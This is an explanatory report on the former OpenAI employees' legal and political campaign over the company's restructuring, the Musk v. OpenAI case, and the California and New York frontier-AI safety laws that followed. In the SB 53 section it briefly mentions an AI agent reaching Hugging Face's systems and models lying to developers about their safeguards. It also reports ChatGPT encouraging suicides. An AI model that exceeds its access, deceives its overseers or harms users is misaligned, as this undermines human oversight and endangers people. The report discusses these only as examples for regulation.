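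## The rejected brief in Musk v. OpenAI and the appeals to state attorneys general

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge and two state attorneys general to hold OpenAI to an old promise that a nonprofit with a duty to the public would control the company. Earlier in the campaign, they had asked for new rules.

### OpenAI's structure and the plan to change it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in early cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. In 2019 the lab estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to its Charter, a public statement of principles, came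 before their financial stake.

The structure also capped profits. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, put the cap at 100 times the money invested. At that cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The nonprofit would also govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to AGI.

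The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The board had legal control but had been unable to enforce its most important decision.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Goldman (2025) later reported, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full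 $40 billion investment led by SoftBank.

Former staff objected at once. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy work, worried that a well-funded nonprofit focused on charity would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Leike, the former co-head of superalignment, wrote that this was not what he had signed up for.

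### The brief of 11 April 2025

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. An amicus, or "friend of the court", is not a party to the case, and the judge decides whether to accept a brief from one. The twelve worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, mostly on safety or policy. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter.

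The former employees argued that removing the nonprofit from control would "fundamentally violate" OpenAI's mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. Their best example was OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

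If a careful competitor were six months from AGI and OpenAI were eight months away, keeping the promise would mean giving up a race that OpenAI might still win, at enormous cost to its investors. A board with a legal duty to the public could accept that cost much more easily than one that had to weigh shareholders' interests. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes the signers as writing that shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

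The promise was always vague, though. It left OpenAI's leaders to decide which competitors counted as safety-conscious and how close to AGI a competitor had to be, so even under the old structure they could probably have found a reason to keep competing.

The signers also described how OpenAI had used the nonprofit structure to recruit. Executives had stressed its importance to staff, and some people who cared about safety turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would hold OpenAI accountable. Their account is decent evidence that the company presented nonprofit control as a serious commitment, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk years earlier, which was the central issue in his lawsuit.

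Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration. He wrote that the dispute over exit agreements had convinced him that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his part in the agreements. He also called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while "providing no real check" on the company's growth.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief. If the Charter never restrained OpenAI, it is unclear what the public would lose if the nonprofit gave up control. One answer is that a court or an attorney general can still enforce a legal duty that managers have ignored for years, but only while the duty exists.

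The brief defended a check inside OpenAI and did not ask for audits, outside testing or a regulator. In the example of the company that tested for biological weapons risk without a biologist, a nonprofit board could have delayed the launch if it had learned of the omission, but nobody outside the company would have been responsible for looking for it.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It pointed out that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were public benefit corporations too. But the former employees had complained that the nonprofit would no longer be in charge, not that OpenAI would abolish it.

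### Why the judge refused it

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief in her order on OpenAI's motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues."

When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a case. The recollections of twelve former employees could add little to that decision, and the judge rejected their brief without finding that they were wrong.

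The judge had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, the youth-led advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed on the day OpenAI announced its plan, supported Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until trial. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Judges usually weigh the public interest when considering such an injunction, so an outside group's view of what the public might lose was relevant. By April she had already ruled on the injunction request. Timing probably explains the different outcomes better than the quality of the briefs does, though her short order doesn't compare the two.

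### What the signers stood to gain or lose

OpenAI was right that some of the twelve had joined Anthropic, which would presumably benefit if a court delayed its competitor's fundraising. Markov was one of them, but his OpenAI shares gave him an opposing interest, and it is impossible to say which was stronger without knowing the size of each.

OpenAI's point about Anthropic does not apply to at least five of the brief's other signers. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry also signed the letter to the attorneys general twelve days later. When OpenAI repeated the point in response to that letter, the organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed it worked at Anthropic.

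Both sides included parties with much larger interests. Musk owned a competing AI company. The News International reported in December 2024 that Meta, another competitor, had urged California's attorney general to block the conversion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later revealed at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

The charity-law argument can be judged without regard to who makes it, while Markov's statements about Altman's honesty depend more on whether readers trust him. He was, however, drawing on an episode for which signed company papers were already public. He also tried to distance himself from Musk, writing on X that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest", though Musk would still have benefited from a ruling in his favor.

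### The letter to the attorneys general

*Not for Private Gain* appeared on 23 April 2025 with more than 30 signers. Ten had worked at OpenAI, including Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser who helped organise the letter. The others included Lessig, Hinton, Mitchell, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The signers also sent the letter to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

The two attorneys general were a better audience than the court because they could already enforce the charity's duty to the public. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had this power because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's Rob Bonta because the charity operated and held assets there. Unlike Musk, they did not first have to persuade a judge that they had a right to sue over the charity.

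The signers argued that building AGI was only one way of pursuing OpenAI's charitable purpose. Brockman had drawn the same distinction in 2019, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The signers concluded from this that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. *Not for Private Gain* compares the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes.

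Two weeks earlier, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked Bonta to halt the plan, but it focused on whether the nonprofit would receive fair value for what it gave up. Hedley's group thought even a fair price would not address the main problem.

OpenAI replied that a nonprofit could do little for humanity if the company it controlled was too poor to compete. According to Obsolete, it told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. The letter's signers answered that money and market share serve the mission only if the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead. They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken its promise to give 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team. They added that if the aim was for an American company to beat a Chinese one, OpenAI could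 help another American company.

The evidence on whether nonprofit control limited OpenAI's fundraising is mixed. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars under that structure, which suggests that it did not prevent the company from raising money. But investors in its latest rounds had demanded the right to withdraw or reduce their funding if the structure did not change, so past fundraising was a poor guide to what OpenAI could raise in future. Zingales thought that capping returns at 100 times the investment barely constrained fundraising. Neither he nor OpenAI could show what would have happened if the attorneys general had refused to allow the restructuring.

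The signers asked the attorneys general to put 13 sets of questions to OpenAI, stop the restructuring and preserve the old safeguards, including the profit caps and the promise to assist a competitor. They also wanted the nonprofit board to have its own staff, budget and expertise, and wanted any director who had undermined the board's integrity in deciding on the restructuring to be removed. They encouraged the attorneys general to oversee these changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so. This was the closest the letter came to calling for mandatory outside oversight, but the body would have checked OpenAI's governance, not its models.

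### OpenAI changes the plan

Twelve days after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) attributes the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with both attorneys general.

OpenAI still intended to become a public benefit corporation and remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked like one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". *Obsolete* counters that the caps only matter if OpenAI becomes fantastically profitable, so investors probably wouldn't fight to remove them unless they thought that was possible.

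"Control" could also mean much less than before. The old structure let the nonprofit direct the business itself, but under the new one it might only choose the directors. OpenAI had a separate reason to give it that power. The Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

The organisers therefore wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, and in August they helped organise a letter in which more than 100 people and groups, including former OpenAI staff, called for greater transparency, according to Encode (2025). In September the attorneys general sent OpenAI a harsh letter after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and wrote that they would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely.

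### The conditions of October 2025

On 27 and 28 October 2025, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. The table compares the result with what came before. It relies mainly on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which the organisers of the Not For Private Gain campaign assessed the deal.

| Feature | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
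|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond its shares | Approval of safety and security decisions; appoints directors and can remove them |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost not at all | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
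| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, in the Charter, but not in the corporation's founding certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

The most important safety condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

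This would help in the case of the missing biologist, because the committee could halt the launch and insist on a test with an expert. On paper, that power is stronger than what SB 1047's final text gave auditors.

But the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, who can only act on a gap they know about. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board, though he can attend its meetings and see its information. At first, every other nonprofit director sat on both boards, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The same person might approve a launch date as a director of the corporation and later decide, as a director of the nonprofit, whether to stop the launch. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have one more director serve only on the nonprofit board.

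The nonprofit's right to extra shares depends on a very large rise in OpenAI's value over 15 years, so the body that is supposed to slow the company down when necessary benefits financially if the company grows quickly. Hedley and the other organisers thought this could bias decisions about releases. They also noted that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

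### What the attorneys general can enforce

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that neither side can end alone. If OpenAI breaks it, Bonta's office can go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter. The corporation must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

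OpenAI must give the office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move of its headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to examine these changes at OpenAI's expense.

None of this requires OpenAI to notify the state before it releases a model or to hand over the test results. The attorneys general can't block a release by themselves. In principle, they could sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would first have to learn what had happened, probably after the release, and then prove the motive. Hedley's group wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to keep written records of its decisions as it made them, which would make such a case much easier to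 bring.

The scope of the committee's authority is also partly secret, because the California agreement defines it by reference to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The company must still notify the state before materially changing that authority.

The deal therefore includes some mandatory external oversight, since officials in the two states can enforce it in court. But they oversee the nonprofit's directors, who make the safety judgements. The deal also binds only OpenAI, not other developers such as Anthropic, Google and Meta.

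The company's critics had mixed reactions. Markov told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general something to enforce. Hedley and his colleagues judged it a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary" to the charity's mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, but the attempt failed.

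### How much the former employees contributed

Both attorneys general were examining OpenAI well before April 2025. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start around spring 2024. Jennings credits OpenAI's reversal in May to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Neither her announcement nor the California agreement mentions the former employees.

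Officials have a reason to claim the credit, but OpenAI's account from May partly agrees with theirs. The company also had more reason to listen to the attorneys general than to the former employees, who had no comparable power. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and a long fight would have threatened the SoftBank money.

OpenAI's thanks to "civic leaders" might include the former employees, but it could equally refer to the California coalition or to people who never spoke publicly. The reversal came twelve days after the letter, which is weak evidence that the letter caused it, since talks with two state governments about the structure of a $300 billion company had presumably already begun.

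The substance matches more closely. Hedley's group had asked for a duty to the mission that attorneys general could enforce, for independent directors, and for OpenAI to keep its promise to stop and assist. The October deal contains a version of each. The Charter is the most suggestive item, because an official concerned only with a fair price for charitable assets would have had little reason to insist on it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". However, Jennings says she had focused on the safety mission and nonprofit control since her review began, six months before the letter. This is her own later account, but nothing on record contradicts it.

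Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI, because a court might undo whatever the company did. His takeover attempt gave OpenAI its own reason to keep voting power with the nonprofit. The deaths linked to ChatGPT gave the attorneys general a new reason to demand safety terms in the autumn.

The former employees probably made it easier for officials to treat this as a dispute about safety as well as money, because they could explain from experience what nonprofit control was supposed to prevent. The two offices would likely have extracted some concessions without them. It is harder to guess whether those would have included the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI told California that the committee already had that power, so the attorneys general preserved it and wrote it into a contract.

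### The trial of 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the October conversion. A complete victory could have restored much of what the twelve former employees had tried to defend. But Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Safety was relevant only to whether OpenAI had kept its charitable commitments.

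Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, testified for Musk on 7 May. A trial was the right place for the factual claims that the judge had refused to read in a brief, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her about them there.

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, when colleagues commonly discussed AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she testified, as quoted in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. OpenAI dissolved the team in late 2024 and offered its members other jobs, but about half left the company. She saw no role that would let her continue the work, and told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without it. She also thought the directors who arrived after Altman's return had less safety experience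 than those they replaced.

Campbell conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that significant funding was probably necessary. She also agreed that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but maintained that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The letter had drawn the same distinction between building AGI and making sure that it goes well. The distinction is logically consistent, but it means accepting that OpenAI might fulfil its mission while someone else builds the technology, which few investors would fund.

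Campbell had also signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. She said she had feared the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She also said that xAI, Musk's company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This hurt Musk's standing as a champion of safe AI but did not rebut his claim that OpenAI had broken a promise. She criticized xAI under oath as Musk's witness, which makes the rest of her testimony easier to believe.

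She described a change in priorities over several years but did not identify a particular dangerous release. Other witnesses spoke more directly about whether the nonprofit could supervise the business. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified about a claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He said that if this was true, a nonprofit board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer stressed that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that a board doing its job could have obtained more.

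On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after a three-year limit had expired. The Decoder (2026) reported that they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. The case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and no court has tested the former employees' account of that mission.

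Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge expected him to struggle on appeal, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

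The verdict left the attorneys general's conditions in force and removed an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the company, by then valued at $852 billion, as still on track for one of the largest such sales in history. New shareholders would have no say over the safety committee, but if their shares carried ordinary voting rights, they could join a vote to remove the corporation's directors.

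## The state laws that followed the veto of SB 1047

California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI safety laws in the two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. At some point in 2025, bills in all three states included a requirement that developers undergo yearly outside audits. California and New York dropped the requirement, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

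In September 2024 Newsom asked three people for advice on AI guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more about their safety practices and outsiders check what they publish.

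They thought outside checks were essential because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and no developer fully understands these models. They also defined outsiders more strictly than most of the former employees had. They counted as third parties only those with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, and put paid contractors, including auditors a company hires, in a separate category.

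For unpaid outsiders, the obstacle is that developers' terms of service often forbid safety research. A researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards by tricking it into giving dangerous instructions can lose her account or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues favoured a "safe harbor" like the one that protects people who look for security flaws in software. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this in March 2024. It would help mostly after a launch, when outsiders can use the model. In the earlier example of a company that tested for weapons risk without a biologist, an independent biologist could then find what the tests missed, but so could someone seeking help to cause harm.

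The working group wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had before a launch, whether the developer paid them, and what it forbade them to disclose. Toner had told the Senate that a company can truthfully claim outside testing even when the testers saw very little, and these disclosures were a good answer to that problem.

Bommasani and colleagues open their chapter on whistleblowers with the former employees, citing *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an example of insiders speaking out. They then suggest that legislators consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, such as a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy. The letter's signers had made the same argument a year earlier, but Bommasani and colleagues cite a survey of existing whistleblower statutes as their source for this gap in the law. They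 deliberately left out non-disclosure agreements, so they did not address the contracts that had started the dispute at OpenAI.

People from the campaign could also influence the report as reviewers. Toner, Harris, Lessig and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, were among 24 people who reviewed the March 2025 draft, though there is no public record of what they asked for or whether the writers agreed.

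### SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In April the bill contained only protection for AI whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits came later.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) supported the whistleblower clauses on the grounds that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information. The bill's sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, wrote that AI researchers and engineers "will likely be the first to know" about a serious danger, and that broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements might stop them from reporting it. They added that dangerous behaviour at an AI company might not be illegal.

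These arguments closely follow what the former employees wrote in 2024. Saunders and Kokotajlo had used almost the same words about who would be "the first to know". But the Senate Judiciary Committee named none of the former employees, and two of the bill's three sponsors had worked on SB 1047, so those two had probably made these arguments many times themselves. The sponsors also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, which made it easier to present the bill as a modest step.

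The committee had received no opposition to SB 53 by its deadline, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. The working group's final report appeared three weeks later, so the bill's whistleblower protections cannot have come from it, although the group's March draft may have affected the details.

### The audit clause of July 2025

After the report came out, Wiener rewrote the bill to require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. When the bill reached the Assembly, its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed adding audits, and Wiener agreed. The committee's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the audit clause in full.

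From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's team needed someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in AI safety, and the company had to let them see whatever they reasonably needed. They would answer two questions:

1. Had the company substantially complied with its own safety plan?
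2. Was any part of the plan too unclear for an auditor to tell?

The second question partly addressed the weakness of auditing a company against its own plan. The auditor would have reported a vague promise, but not a clear promise that was inadequate, such as the ten tests without a biologist.

Few people would have seen the results. The company would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The attorney general would then have published only anonymised information from the summaries, though with so few companies covered, readers might sometimes have guessed which one had failed. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000, a small sum compared with what a frontier developer might pay for an audit.

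The committee argued for outside audits by saying that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It relied heavily on the working group's chapter on third-party assessment, although the experts had not meant auditors hired by the companies. Several people had complained about the experts' draft that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The committee took this complaint seriously and set a date well in advance, so that companies would know they had to buy audits in 2030 and auditing firms would have time to prepare.

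That is a sensible way to create a market, but 2030 was four years after the 2026 date that the final text of SB 1047 had set for the first audits.

California was considering a loose form of licensing for AI auditors in a separate bill. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the proposal, also from Bauer-Kahan, to enrol auditors with a government agency and set minimum standards for their work. Together with the July clause, it would have come fairly close to what Toner had asked Congress for, although her proposal went further by having a federal authority license the auditors.

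### Industry's objections

The committee approved SB 53 9–0 with the audits included, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Opponents had many other objections to the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups argued, as they had against SB 1047, that SB 53 should regulate risky models instead of large developers. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a very capable model with fewer resources. Newsom had given the same argument as his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. Yet he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, but more likely he objected to them less because SB 53 required less of developers.

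The trade groups had a better argument about security. They compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and the schedule for emptying its vault. The July text already allowed companies to redact such details but required them to describe what they had removed and why.

They also feared that workers would abuse the whistleblower clauses and expose trade secrets, and they objected to treating contractors as employees. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, thought the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and the required planning impractical. Part of its letter was out of date, because it criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that had been in the April version but was gone by July.

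### How California lost its audits

By 5 September the audit clause was gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's next analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of the audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify whose concerns they were.

The objections that the committee printed in July don't settle the matter, because they responded to a version of the bill without audits. The Business Software Alliance, which had publicly opposed third-party audits of AI models in October 2024, was not among the bill's registered opponents in July, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists it among them as of 9 September. It may have joined because of the audits, but it may equally have had other reasons, and nothing on record shows that it asked for the audits to be deleted.

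Soon after the bill passed, a reporter asked Wiener about the late amendments, and he said he could not recall the details. His office later declined to name the people and organisations involved, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The legislature gave the newspaper letters from dozens of groups but no direct correspondence with Wiener.

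There was also little time for public debate on the bill. The Assembly held the September hearing because it had changed the bill so much since July. Bauer-Kahan limited each side to two main witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

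### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require audits. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, and xAI was the only other known frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so the law may have covered others.

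California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. Companies set these thresholds and choose which tests to run. Saunders and Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047 largely because it would have made developers show that they were keeping their promises, and SB 53 gives them much of that.

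A developer can still weaken the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop a test shortly before a launch and explain why a few weeks later. Rivals, journalists and employees could at least see the change.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a company that used none can comply by saying so. The July version of the bill would have required companies to disclose how long outside testers had access before release, whether they were independent and what restrictions they worked under. The governor's experts had wanted these details disclosed, but the final law doesn't require it.

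The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, as Toner had asked for in her Senate testimony. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model counts only once it results in death or injury, when a warning is much less useful. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if someone had stolen OpenAI's best models in the way Saunders told the Senate was possible.

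Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it kills or injures someone. So the AI agent that reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 might fall outside the law, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* calls the requirement to report such deception a world first and gives the example of developers discovering, during routine testing, that a model has lied about how well its safeguards work.

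Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The July version of the bill had allowed up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put lives at risk. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, but the penalty may still matter because a lawsuit could embarrass the company and reveal documents it wants to keep private.

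Enforcement also needs people who can recognise a violation. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight more staff for the bill, at about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The estimate covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some money for outside consultants. It seems to date from before the Office of Emergency Services took over incident reports. Even so, a team like that could spot a missing document far more easily than a badly designed biology test. An independent auditor might help to catch that kind of flaw.

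### Who may report what in California

SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model that evades control.

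These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. A developer cannot punish them for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

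If the engineer who noticed the missing biologist works on the company's weapons-risk tests, she is a covered employee. The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, even though no rule required a biologist. If she works on billing software and hears about the problem secondhand, she is not covered, but she could still use California's general whistleblower law to report that the company had broken its published framework. If the framework never promised a biologist, there would be no violation to report, and she would be in much the same position as the letter's signers in 2024.

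The July bill would have protected her in either job, along with contractors, unpaid advisers and board members involved in assessing catastrophic risk. It would also have barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that did such work. All of this was gone by September, which was a serious loss for anyone who wants more third-party testing.

Neither version protected someone who went to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* had asked for such protection in urgent cases or when other channels failed, and named the "right to warn" as a precedent. The former employees' idea thus reached the debate over the bill through another group, but the legislature did not adopt it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies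 to tell staff about their rights, but was disappointed overall.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both houses passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

When the California privacy committee added audits to SB 53, it cited New York as an example. In its July analysis, the committee called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and treated the passage of the RAISE Act as a sign of how important auditing was. But the analysis's footnote links to an earlier draft of the New York bill. The final law has no annual audit requirement, and the legislature may already have removed the requirement by the time the committee cited the bill.

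The New York draft set a more demanding standard for audits. Its auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the act itself, while California's would have checked only whether the developer followed its own plan.

The maximum penalties also fell. In the draft that the California committee described, they were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the final version, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, according to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

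New York gives companies three days to report an incident, 12 fewer than California. The first report may contain mistakes, since investigators often know little by then, but a state that wants to prevent further harm can't wait for a complete account.

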